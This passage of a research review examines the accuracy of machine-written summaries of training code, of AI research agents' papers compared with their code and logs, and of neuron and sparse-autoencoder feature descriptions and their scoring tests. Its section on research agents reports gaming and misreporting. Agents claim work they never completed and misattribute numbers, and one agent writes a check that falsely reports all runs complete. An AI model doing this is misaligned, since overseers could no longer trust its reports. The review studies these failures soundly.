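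The abstract presents these figures as shares of the 80 summaries, but 47.9% of 80 is not a whole number. The paper elsewhere refers to "summary segments", so the percentages are probably shares of individual sections.

Omissions were about four times as common as inventions, but the study's setup made that result more likely. The researchers told the model not to invent anything and to write "Not specified" where the report lacked information, and they capped the summaries at 90 or 180 tokens (words or pieces of words). A model allowed longer summaries and asked for detail might omit less and invent more. The ratio therefore can't be assumed to hold for code summaries, especially those of training code, where an omission can also make a true statement misleading. For example, "batch size 8" misleads mainly because it leaves out the number of processors and accumulation steps.

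Neither study singles out training pipelines. Companies' private code may be even harder to summarize accurately. Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025) conclude in *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* that models are more likely to invent things about private code, because little or none of it was in their training data. The researchers also warn that a model's high confidence does not show that it is right.

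### Papers that do not match their code

Research on machine-learning papers comes closer to training pipelines. A paper's method section is in effect a summary of code, though usually one written by people. In *SciCoQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) collected 92 real mismatches between papers and their code from 72 papers, mostly in AI. Of these, 42 came from issues that users had posted on GitHub and 50 from reports by researchers who had tried to reproduce published results.

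About a quarter of the mismatches concerned the algorithm and another quarter the loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. The rest concerned the model's design, the data, the training procedure or the evaluation. In one case, a paper described adjusting a layer's output with two computed values, but the code first squeezed both values into the range from 0 to 1.

Since Baumgärtner and Gurevych collected known mismatches, their data does not show how common mismatches are. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give a rough idea in *Dude*. They ran their detection system, also called Dude, on 20 papers from two leading AI conferences, and it reported 45 valid mismatches and three false ones. The papers therefore had more than two valid mismatches each on average, and the system may have missed others. Given these human errors, machine-written summaries should not be compared with an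 error-free human author.

Language models are better at confirming a mismatch between a paper and its code than at finding every mismatch. Baumgärtner and Gurevych gave 22 models the papers and the code, and the best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7% of the real mismatches. Models did worse as the combined length of the paper and code increased. The hardest mismatches to find were important steps in the code that the paper never mentioned. A model that checks each of the paper's claims against the code can miss these steps because no claim refers to them.

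Dude addresses this by having some agents (models that can use tools and work through many steps) start from the paper and others from the code. Of the same 92 mismatches, GPT-5.4 found 58.7% working alone and 80.4% when used in Dude. The two studies used different LLM judges to decide what counted as a match, so the rise from 46.7% to 58.7% may not be due entirely to better models. The gain from 58.7% to 80.4% is more reliable because both figures come from one study with one judge.

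These results do not cover every error in the invented summary, because Baumgärtner and Gurevych excluded wrong default settings if a configuration file or command could supply the value in the paper. This exclusion often applies to wrong learning rates and batch sizes, and to some of the wrong training settings in MCGenie's cards.

### Research agents that describe their own experiments

AI agents now run experiments and write papers about them. An agent has an advantage over other summarisers because it wrote the code and has the logs, but its account can still be wrong.

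Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, provide some of the most direct evidence on training pipelines. They had three agents write 39 papers each on 13 topics in computer science, including computer vision and language processing. Two of the researchers then compared every paper with its code and results. They counted a mismatch if reported numbers differed from the output, if the code lacked a component that the paper described, or if hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) differed from the configuration file. The rates varied enormously:

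| Agent | Papers with a mismatch |
|---|---|
| Codex, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 | 5% |
| Claude Code, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | 31% |
| Kimi Code, with Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 | 77% |

The problems would have been hard to notice from the papers alone. An automatic reviewer that saw only the text gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, compared with 5.42 for human submissions to a leading conference. Reviewing agents that could also inspect the code and logs scored Claude Code's papers 0.85 points lower.

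*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on harder work, mostly in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and chemistry. Nine agents each wrote papers on 15 open problems proposed by scientists. An LLM judge, GPT-6 Astra, checked the papers against the code and logs, and 114 of the 135 failed its integrity check. In 90 papers the description did not match the code, in 85 the numbers contradicted the records, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had not completed. Many papers had more than one fault.

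A single violation, even a small one, was enough to fail a paper. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the verdicts and found one paper that claimed 400 passes over the training data when the logs showed 320, and another that claimed ten repetitions of an experiment when the agent had run nine. Papers almost never failed the criteria for outright cheating, such as typing results directly into the code.

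The strongest agent did far better than the agents did overall. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, and none of its papers had a mismatch with the code. Six of the other agents passed on none of theirs. But GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the papers again. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12 of them, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. Like GPT-6 Astra, it rated the papers by OpenAI's agents as the cleanest. The difference between agents is therefore better established than the overall failure rate.

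#### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also checked the sources of 256 numbers from 18 of the papers. Of the 211 that were experimental results, 53 lacked proper support. Six of those had no source in the agent's files, and the other 47 were real values from the wrong experiment, measure or run. For example, one paper reported an error of 0.045 for its proposed method, but that value was the standard deviation from a different experiment. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers estimated that about four in five unsupported numbers were real values used in the wrong place.

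The obvious check, searching the files for each reported number, is almost useless because most of the unsupported numbers appear somewhere in the files. It accepted 87% to 95% of them. Claude Opus 5.5, given the passage and the three best-matching entries from the files, did better but still accepted 19 of the 47 misplaced numbers. A checker must identify which run produced a number, much as a reader of training code must identify which file set the learning rate.

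An agent can build its mistakes into its own checks. Lee and colleagues inspected the records of 64 agent runs and found that in 58 the agent had accepted weak evidence that its work was complete or correct. In one of those 58, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four methods at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program that checked for missing runs against this incomplete schedule, so the program reported 41 of 41 runs complete although four planned runs had never started.

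#### Systems that keep track of evidence

Requiring a system to connect each claim to its evidence eliminates some errors. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) audited 15 papers from each of five AI research systems, on problems such as distributing language models across processors. The method section matched the code in 20% to 80% of papers from the four existing systems, depending on the system, and in 14 of 15 papers from their own system, ScientistOne. ScientistOne attaches a source, such as a line in a log, to each factual claim in its notes and checks the draft against those sources before finishing. An LLM judged the matches and counted only fundamentally different algorithms as mismatches, so a paper with a wrong learning rate could have passed.

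Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, report similar results for a system that records the sources, code and experiments behind its conclusions. Between 3.6% and 16.7% of its claims did not match their evidence, depending on the task and the kind of evidence, and its mismatch rate was lower than that of three other systems in every comparison. Both groups evaluated systems they had built themselves.

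Simpler supervision can also work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports two case studies in which researchers found five instances of a subordinate agent inventing or misrepresenting results. The supervising agent, which had instructions to double-check the others' work, caught all five before the final draft. Five cases are too few to give a reliable detection rate.

### Documentation that goes out of date

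A correct summary of training code can become outdated if the training setup changes and nobody updates the summary. If the company in the invented example moved to 32 processors, the effective batch size would double from 512 to 1,024, and a summary that gave it as 512 would be wrong. The misleading comment about the learning rate may also have been accurate until a colleague added the override without updating it.

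Baumgärtner and Gurevych list several reasons why a paper may not match its code. Among them, the code may have been updated after the manuscript was written, the paper may simplify for the reader, or one person may have written the paper and another the code. MCGenie's error about Whisper's frequency channels came from a paper that described an older version.

Language models can make old information look current. When a model bases a summary on an outdated comment, the summary has a new date, and the reader loses clues that the information might be wrong, such as the comment's age. Outdated descriptions also distort evaluation. Bae and colleagues note that many automatic tests score a summary by its similarity to an existing human-written one. If the human-written summary is out of date, a correct summary scores lower because it differs.

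Researchers have long worked on detecting comments that no longer match the code. Baumgärtner and Gurevych point out that these methods typically compare a single function with its own comment or description. Such a comparison would catch a comment that contradicts the line below it, but would miss one made false by a launch script in another folder.

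## How are neuron and feature descriptions written, and how often are they wrong?

Unlike training code, which people write, neurons and features form during training, so the explainer has to work out from examples what each one responds to.

### The explain-and-simulate procedure

Most machine-written descriptions come from some version of a procedure that Steven Bills and nine colleagues at OpenAI published in May 2023. They applied it to 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe how it works:

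1. The researchers run 50,000 texts through the target model and record the neuron's activation on each token.
2. They show the explainer, GPT-4, the 20 texts with the highest activations, and GPT-4 writes a short phrase saying what the neuron responds to.
3. They give only this phrase to another copy of GPT-4, the simulator, which predicts the neuron's activation on each token of some test texts.
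4. They calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations, and this is the description's score.

If aᵢ is the real activation on token i, sᵢ is the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their averages, the correlation is:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²]

A score of 1 means that the two sets of numbers rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they show no such relationship. In an invented example, GPT-4 describes a neuron as "names of fruit", and the test text is "I bought apples and pears":

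| | I | bought | apples | and | pears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Simulated activation | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The averages are 3 and 4. The numerator is 90 and the two sums under the root are 80 and 120, so r = 90 / √(80 × 120), or about 0.92. If the neuron responded only to apples, its activation on "pears" would be 0 and the score would fall to 0.61. But the same wrong description would score a perfect 1 on the text "I bought apples and bread", because that text contains no word for which the description predicts the wrong activation.

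Bills and colleagues also used a more demanding test, called ablation scoring. They replaced the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones in GPT-2 XL as it ran and measured how much the model's next-word predictions changed. A description scored 1 if the predictions stayed the same and 0 if the simulated activations did no better than the neuron's average activation. This test took a lot of compute, so they relied mostly on correlation after finding it a reasonable substitute.

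Both models are old, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, but that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. Atkinson and Feucht cite an average of 0.147 for one layer. Scores were lower in later layers and fell sharply for larger target models. GPT-4 also wrote worse descriptions than people did. OpenAI also noted that the descriptions were too broad.

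### Testing descriptions as claims

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Jing Huang and colleagues tested the high-scoring descriptions. They reported that about 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons (0.6%) had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, and they randomly sampled 300 of these. They treated each description as a claim that the neuron is active on everything the description covers and on nothing else.

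To test the first half of the claim, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put each one in a sentence. To test the second half, they searched a large text collection for passages that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the description covered them. The researchers checked the test sentences by hand, found over 95% valid and removed the rest.

Precision was 0.64, so the neuron was active on 64% of the examples that its description covered. Recall was 0.50, so the description covered only half of the examples that activated the neuron. The neuron that GPT-4 described as "days of the week" was active on a sentence about Wednesday but not on one about Thursday, and it was also active on a sentence about Philadelphia. The test was strict, because it counted any activation above zero. Still, the descriptions had an F1 score, which combines precision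 and recall, of 0.56, compared with 0 when descriptions were paired with neurons at random.

Among these 300 neurons, the F1 score had a correlation of −0.1 with GPT-4's original score, so a reader could not use the original scores to pick out the most accurate of these best-scoring descriptions. The scores may still be useful across all neurons, because these 300 all had original scores between 0.8 and 1, and correlations tend to be weak within such a narrow range.

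Huang and colleagues explain that a wrong description can score so well because OpenAI calculated the score from only ten texts, five with the highest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose that a neuron responds only to "2000" and GPT-4 describes it as "year 2000 and 2001". The description is wrong about half of what it covers, but the score will fall only if one of the ten texts mentions 2001. If one text in a thousand mentions it, the chance that at least one of the five random texts does is about 0.5%.

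#### Changing the neurons

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affected the model's behaviour as the descriptions implied. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron carries the year, giving it the value it has when the model reads "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The researchers ran similar swaps on tasks such as converting units, changing the tense of verbs and naming capital cities. The concepts in these tasks covered about 80,000 of the descriptions.

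Since single neurons rarely have much influence, the researchers swapped groups of neurons whose descriptions mentioned the relevant concept, starting with the highest-scoring. On most tasks, this changed the answers about as often as swapping random neurons. Neurons with descriptions about numbers changed the answers more often than random ones, but far less often than neurons the researchers chose by measuring which were most active on the relevant words. They found no task where changing one neuron was enough to change the answer.

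Part of this failure comes from the neurons, because a description could be accurate about when a neuron is active even if the neuron has no noticeable effect on its own. But the groups chosen by measured activation had much stronger effects, so more influential neurons existed and the researchers did not find them using the descriptions. An engineer who used the descriptions to decide which part of the model to edit would have done about as well by choosing at random.

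#### Vague wording

Some descriptions are hard to test because it is unclear exactly what they cover. Huang and colleagues found the phrase "related to" in more than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions. One neuron supposedly responds to "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might mean Italian food, pizza ingredients or both. Another description is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether the neuron also responds to question marks. A person who wrote such a phrase could explain it, but readers of a file of 307,200 descriptions have no one to ask. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, might work better than English. This would remove the ambiguity, but readers would need training to understand the descriptions.

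### Why descriptions go wrong

#### The explainer sees only the strongest examples

An explainer that reads only the texts that activate a neuron most strongly may miss what the neuron does the rest of the time. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng) found that the highest activations account for a very small percentage of a neuron's effect on the model. Inputs that cause weaker activations are often very different from the strongest examples, which do not reliably predict them. Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a neuron as a weighted combination of concepts instead of a single concept.

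#### One neuron or feature may respond to several things

A short phrase cannot accurately describe a neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts, or to something people have no word for. Bills and colleagues found indirect evidence that this lowered the scores of their descriptions. They also adjusted directions in GPT-2 XL's activations until the descriptions fitted better. Atkinson and Feucht report that the average score in one layer was 0.718 for these directions and 0.147 for the neurons. The comparison favours the directions because the researchers had optimised them for the score.

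Sparse autoencoders separate such concepts only partly. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature of Qwen3-4B, a small language model from China, that responds to the word "amnesty" and also to "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong". The last three share the letters "mst" but have unrelated meanings. An explainer that has to give one concept will either leave out some of these words or choose a phrase so broad that it covers thousands of others.

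#### The pattern depends on the collection of texts

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues looked at the sentences that most strongly activated neurons in BERT, a language model Google introduced in 2018. For one neuron, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described events and began with a date, such as "On 15 September 1940". Those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher who used only one of these collections could have written a convincing description of the neuron that did not fit the other two.

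The researchers found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across four collections. Two people looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set came from a neuron, a random direction in BERT's activations or a random draw. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons and 82% of those from random directions, but in only 14% of the randomly drawn sets. A clear pattern is therefore weak evidence that a neuron or direction stands for a concept.

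Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection also occupies its own region, so a different group of similar sentences lies furthest along the same direction in each collection. The experiment used one activation per sentence in an old model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to features that respond to single words. Their recommendation to test on several collections applies in either case.

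A collection can also lack texts that activate a feature. The standard procedure then has no examples to show the explainer, and researchers call the feature "dead". Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, generated texts to try to activate 1,850 supposedly dead features of Google's Gemma 2. They activated 62% of the features from the main stream of activations that runs between the layers, and 9.1% of those from a particular component inside the layers. Most of the successful texts consisted of a start marker and one token.

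#### What activates a feature may differ from what it does

A description based on activating texts covers only a feature's inputs, not its effect on the model's output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that is active on sentences about competition in business and finance. When they strengthened it, the model wrote more about war. The connection is that the feature promotes words for war in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". An engineer who had only the input description would not expect the model to start writing about war.

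Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried two ways of describing the output side. One multiplies the feature's direction v by W, the matrix that the model uses in its last step to turn an activation into a score for every token:

scores = W × LayerNorm(v)

LayerNorm is a standard rescaling step. The explainer then receives the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest. The other method strengthens the feature while the model processes 32 short texts, then lists the tokens whose scores change most. Both methods take much less computation than running the model on a large collection of text.

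They compared these descriptions with the standard kind on about 12,000 features and neurons from four models, using one test for each side:

- **Input:** Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if average activation was higher on the first five.
- **Output:** GPT-4o mini read three sets of text that the target model had written with different features strengthened, and it picked the set that matched the description. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

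Standard descriptions generally did better on the input test and output-based ones on the output test, often by a wide margin. Descriptions that combined the two kinds of evidence were usually best on both tests. On Gemma 2, they beat the best single method by 6 to 10 percentage points. Even the best methods passed the output test for only about 66% of features in the main stream and 45 to 50% of those from inside the layers. The researchers call this test fairly noisy, so some failures may be due to noise rather than bad descriptions.

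They also compared standard and output-based descriptions of 100 features by hand, choosing descriptions that had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for only 41% of the features. For 23%, they described different but compatible aspects of the feature, and for another 23%, the output-based description was more general. For the remaining 13%, the descriptions had no clear connection. Two quite different descriptions of the same feature can therefore both pass, so a description that passes may still be incomplete.

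Output-based descriptions depend on lists of tokens, so they work poorly for features that are hard to express in words, such as those that track a position in the text.

### Using descriptions in research

Researchers often take existing descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features and their machine-written descriptions. In *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) retrieved 4,434 descriptions of features that were more active on texts with strong storytelling. They had already sorted the features by whether each one best tracked the characters, the order of events or the setting.

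The descriptions contained some useful information. A simple classifier that was given only the descriptions scored 0.53 to 0.58 at predicting the category, compared with 0.33 for guessing. But many descriptions mentioned only grammar or punctuation. For example, three Gemma 2 features from three different categories were described as "punctuation marks and sentence endings", "end punctuation in sentences" and "punctuation and sentence-ending cues".

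These descriptions may be true, since stories could differ from other texts in their punctuation, but they are too similar to show how the features differ. A researcher who searched Neuronpedia for features about characters would miss the one that tracked characters best through punctuation.

### What newer explainers gain

#### SAGE: testing several hypotheses

Han and colleagues' system, SAGE, treats a description as a hypothesis to test. GPT-5 reads the ten texts that activate a feature most strongly and proposes four explanations. For each one, it writes a new text that should activate the feature and runs it through the target model to check whether it does. It then accepts, rejects or revises the explanation, or tries another text. The final description combines the accepted explanations, so it can cover a feature that responds to several things.

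Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's method on three models, using GPT-5 for both. They measured generative accuracy as the share of new sentences, written from the description alone, that activate the feature to at least half its highest level in the original examples. They measured predictive accuracy as the correlation between simulated and real activations, much like OpenAI's score.

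Averaged over the 12 layers tested, generative accuracy was 0.59 for SAGE and 0.30 for Neuronpedia's method. The largest gap was in layer 23 of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, where SAGE scored 0.67 and Neuronpedia's method 0.12. Predictive accuracy differed much less, averaging 0.71 for SAGE and 0.64 for Neuronpedia's method. A broad description can predict activations fairly well on existing texts and still give a writer little idea of how to activate the feature.

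For example, Neuronpedia described one Qwen3-4B feature as "English negative contractions using 'n't'". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", neither of which activated the feature, and narrowed the description to "can't". The existing examples fitted both descriptions, so only new text could show which was right.

The study covers only ten features per layer, so a single feature going from complete failure to complete success changes a layer's generative accuracy by 0.1. The figures for individual layers are therefore much less certain than the overall improvement.

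#### SAEExplainer: training on activations

SAGE repeats its experiments for every feature. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses such experiments to train an explainer, which can then describe a feature from its direction alone. The explainer first learns from thousands of Neuronpedia descriptions, then writes six candidate descriptions for each of several thousand other features. Another model writes four texts from each candidate, and the candidate's score is the highest activation those texts produce. Training then makes the explainer more likely to write descriptions like the best candidate and less likely to write ones like a weaker candidate. The researchers do this twice.

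They tested the result on 300 new features in each of six layers. The table gives generative accuracy for three of the layers and the results of a test with people:

| Source of the description | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | Gemma 2 27B, layer 22 | Correct answers by people (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's default, by GPT-4o mini | 21.0% | 33.9% | 16.2% | 31.0 |
| Neuronpedia, by GPT-5 | 38.9% | 54.5% | 18.6% | 37.3 |
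| Neuronpedia, by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0% | 55.7% | 18.8% | 40.7 |
| SAEExplainer | 46.1% | 58.4% | 26.6% | 43.7 |

Much of the improvement over Neuronpedia's default comes from using a stronger model. In the Llama layer, switching from GPT-4o mini to Claude Sonnet 4.5 added about 22 percentage points, and SAEExplainer added fewer than three more. In layer 22 of the larger Gemma model, however, GPT-5 and Claude barely improved on the default, and SAEExplainer did clearly better.

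In the human test, three people each read descriptions of 50 features and decided which of two texts with similar meanings activated each feature. Guessing would give 25 correct answers. The default descriptions led to 31 correct answers, the score expected from someone who knew the answer for 12 features and guessed for the other 38. By the same calculation, SAEExplainer's descriptions were enough to know the answer for about 37 features.

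The generative test favours SAEExplainer because SAEExplainer was trained on almost the same task. He and colleagues used different instructions for writing the test texts, but in both training and testing a description succeeds if texts based on it activate the feature. The test resembles measuring precision without recall, since a description that names one reliable trigger can do well even if it omits all the others. In one case, SAEExplainer described a feature as responding to film titles that include the word "Hates", and a text based on this description activated the feature very strongly. This shows that the description names a real trigger, but not that the feature ignores "hates" in ordinary sentences.

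He and colleagues found signs of this trade-off. When they increased the number of candidate descriptions per feature from two to ten, generative accuracy rose but scores on Gur-Arieh and colleagues' output test fell. They suggest that choosing the candidate with the strongest activation favours narrower descriptions, which lose some of the feature's overall meaning. In layer 22 of the larger Gemma model, SAEExplainer passed the output test for 38% of features and Neuronpedia's default for 33%, the rate expected from guessing.

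SAEExplainer wrote fewer interchangeable descriptions than Neuronpedia's default. When He and colleagues examined the pairs of features whose directions differed most, the default had given very similar descriptions to 15.9% of the pairs and SAEExplainer to 3.7%.

#### SAEVerbalizer: matching earlier descriptions

*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also trains a model to describe a feature from its direction, without example texts. The researchers add the direction to the activations of one of Google's Gemma 3 models and train the later layers to produce the feature's Neuronpedia description. Because Neuronpedia's descriptions vary widely in reliability, they first had a language model remove those that were too vague or did not fit the feature's example texts. Once trained, the model can describe new features without a search through a large collection of text.

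A new description counted as a success if an LLM judge thought it agreed with Neuronpedia's. On features drawn from the whole range, agreement was between about 4% and 56%, depending on model size, layer and the amount of training data. The largest model did best, and its agreement reached 80.5% on a selected set of 200 features from the part of the autoencoder that training prioritizes.

Meng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement does not prove that a description is correct. The two descriptions are likely to share mistakes because the model learned from other Neuronpedia descriptions, and a shared mistake counts as a success. The filter removes some bad descriptions, but it relies on the same activating texts, so it cannot detect errors that do not show up in those texts.

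The 56% figure therefore can't be compared with the generative accuracy of SAGE or SAEExplainer, and it doesn't show an improvement over Neuronpedia. Some of the other experiments provide evidence independent of earlier descriptions. For example, when Meng and colleagues added several directions at once, the model wrote a description that combined the directions' meanings. This suggests that the model uses information in the directions themselves, but measuring how often its descriptions are right would require running new texts through the target model.

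## Does a high score mean that a feature description is right?

OpenAI's simulation score requires a predicted activation for every token, so scoring millions of features takes a lot of compute. Paulo and colleagues proposed several tests that take less. In two of them, detection and fuzzing, an LLM judge only has to answer yes or no.

### Detection and fuzzing

In detection, the judge reads a description and a short text and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in the text. In fuzzing, the judge sees the text with some words marked and decides whether those words fit the description. If the description is "days of the week" and the text is "The shop opens on Wednesday", the judge should say yes when "Wednesday" is marked and no when "shop" is marked.

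Paulo and colleagues prefer yes-or-no questions because a typical SAE feature is active on fewer than one text in 10,000. Separating the few activating texts from the rest is therefore more important for a good description than capturing the exact strength of the activation.

They recommend using both tests because each misses something. Suppose a feature responds to the word "the" only in legal documents, and the description is just "the word 'the'". The description would do well at fuzzing, since the judge would approve every marked "the" and reject other marked words. It would do badly at detection, because almost every English text contains "the". But detection doesn't require the judge to identify which word the feature responds to.

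Tests often contain unequal numbers of activating and non-activating texts, so a plain percentage of correct answers can be misleading. Balanced accuracy gives the two groups equal weight:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of activating texts judged "yes" + share of non-activating texts judged "no")

On a test with 20 activating and 5 non-activating texts, a judge that always answers "yes" is right about 20 of the 25, or 80%, but its balanced accuracy is ½ × (1 + 0) = 0.5, the same as guessing. A judge that gets 15 of the activating texts and 4 of the non-activating texts right is correct 76% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is ½ × (0.75 + 0.8) = 0.775.

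### A rule that ignores the description

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2 small. Each test had 20 activating and 5 non-activating texts. The LLM judges had an average balanced accuracy of 0.838. A rule that only counted the marked tokens, without using the description or the words of the text, reached 0.969.

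The number of marked tokens reveals the answer because the test program marks the two kinds of text differently. In an activating text, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in that text. A non-activating text has no activations, so the program marks a fixed number of tokens at randomly sampled positions. That number is the average number of tokens with any activation per activating text, rounded up. More tokens have some activation than reach the 30% threshold, so non-activating texts usually have more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9.

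For example, suppose that in every activating text the feature has an activation of 10 on one word and 1 on the next. The program marks only the first word but counts both as active, so it sets n to 2. Every activating text then has one mark, and every non-activating text has two. Chen shows a real test with this pattern, for GPT-2 feature 24047, in which the counting rule gets all 25 answers right.

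The rule answers "yes" unless a text has exactly n marks, so it needs n, which Chen supplied but an LLM judge doesn't receive. A second rule doesn't need n. It answers "yes" to any text with fewer marks than the most heavily marked text in the same test, and it scored 0.905. Chen had found this rule by looking at the data, so he committed to it in advance and tested it on 500 new features, where it scored 0.902 and the LLM judges scored 0.844. On 27 tests of features from Gemma 2, the rule scored 0.837 and the judges scored 0.794, but that sample is too small to show which is better.

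Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the scoring program's code. His reconstruction reproduced the stored order of the texts in every test, but he could not confirm which version of the program Neuronpedia had run.

The current version of delphi, the public program for these tests, has a similar flaw. It always marks the 25th of 32 tokens in a non-activating text. Only 4.3% of the activating texts that Chen built by the same method had a mark there, so a rule that checked only this position scored 0.978.

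#### Whether the shortcut explains the judges' scores

A judge could match the counting rule's score without the description, but the LLM judges may not have used this shortcut. To find out, Chen gave each non-activating text the marks of an activating text of the same length. The counting rule's score fell to 0.499, no better than guessing. Llama 3.1 70B, which had judged half of the stored tests, scored about 0.86 with either set of marks, so its score did not come from counting them. It must have come from the text, the description or both, and separating these would require a test with the wrong descriptions.

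The other main judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, may have used a different clue. Neuronpedia's texts for GPT-2 are 17 tokens long, and the strongest activation is usually in the middle. Gemini approved activating texts 24 percentage points less often when the middle token was unmarked. For Llama, the difference was about 4 points, which could be due to chance.

The middle token is an even bigger clue in simulation. In 91.3% of the activating texts for the 500 features, the ninth token had the strongest activation. Predicting activation only there gave a correlation of 0.732 with the real activations. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text, used the descriptions and scored 0.478 on 49 features for which the ninth-token rule scored about 0.72.

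Chen then built a test without this clue. He cut 64-token passages from ordinary web text at random points, about ten for each of the 49 features, and left the words unchanged. The middle-token rule's score fell to 0.003. Jev had a correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it used the real descriptions, and 0.013 when Chen shuffled the descriptions between features. Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller open model, scored 0.194 with the real descriptions and 0.019 with the shuffled ones. The descriptions therefore contain information about when the features are active, although a correlation of 0.331 leaves most of the variation unexplained.

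#### Levels and rankings

Jev's score fell from 0.478 to 0.331 even though the descriptions had not changed. In a controlled comparison, scores were 0.084 higher with 17-token texts than with 64-token texts, while centring the activation made almost no difference. A researcher can therefore raise a score just by using shorter texts.

Rankings may be more reliable than the scores themselves, because a flaw that raises every score by a similar amount leaves the order unchanged. Chen ranked the 49 features by Jev's scores on Neuronpedia's texts and again by Jev's scores on the web passages, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.732. The Neuronpedia ranking had a lower correlation, 0.512, with a ranking by how well the middle-token rule did. Chen concludes that how high a description scores on these tests is little evidence about the description, but that his results do not show published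 rankings to be wrong.

This is weaker than showing that the rankings are right. To check his test for distorted rankings, Chen also added an artificial clue to half of the features. The test detected no distortion in any of 200 trials, but the clue had raised the scores while barely changing the order, so nobody yet knows how well the test would detect a ranking that really was distorted.

### Random networks and random directions

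A fair test can still give a high score to a feature that reflects nothing the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia language models and on copies of them with random numbers in place of the trained weights. The random copies cannot produce sensible text. For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features and then acted as the judge in a fuzzing test.

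The judge's score is the chance that it rates a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores of the trained network and the random copies overlapped. In smaller models, the random copies scored worse relative to the trained network. A control that replaced each word with new random numbers every time it appeared scored close to 0.5, so the test does not give everything a high score.

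The likely reason is that a random network still treats a word in much the same way each time it appears. An SAE can therefore find features for single words. One feature of an untrained Pythia network responded to the word "papers". Llama described it correctly, but the description is about the input text more than anything the network does with it. In another random copy, a feature responded to "Stark" in "Starkville" and "Tony Stark". Llama wrongly described it as nouns for "individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something".

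Heap and colleagues found that features in the trained network's later layers responded to a wider range of words, and some of these features still had high scores. Features of the random copies mostly responded to one or a few words. The average score does not show this difference. The researchers argue that a high average score is not evidence that SAEs have found anything of interest in a trained model, but they do not claim that SAEs find nothing of interest.

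In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized parts of the SAE but left the trained model, Gemma 2 2B, unchanged. GPT-4o mini described 200 features of each SAE, then judged 50 activating and 50 non-activating texts for each feature. Because each feature had equal numbers of both kinds of text, plain accuracy equals balanced accuracy.

A normally trained SAE scored 0.90, and one whose feature directions had to stay close to their random starting points scored 0.88. (The paper's abstract gives 0.87 for its random baselines.) The constrained SAE also did as well as the normal one (0.73 versus 0.72) when the researchers used the features to edit facts in the model, such as the country a city is in.

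This near-tie counts less against feature descriptions than it may seem to, because Korznikov and colleagues constrained only the half of the SAE that rebuilds activations. Training could still determine which texts activated each feature, which is all the descriptions covered. When they instead fixed the other half at random values, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

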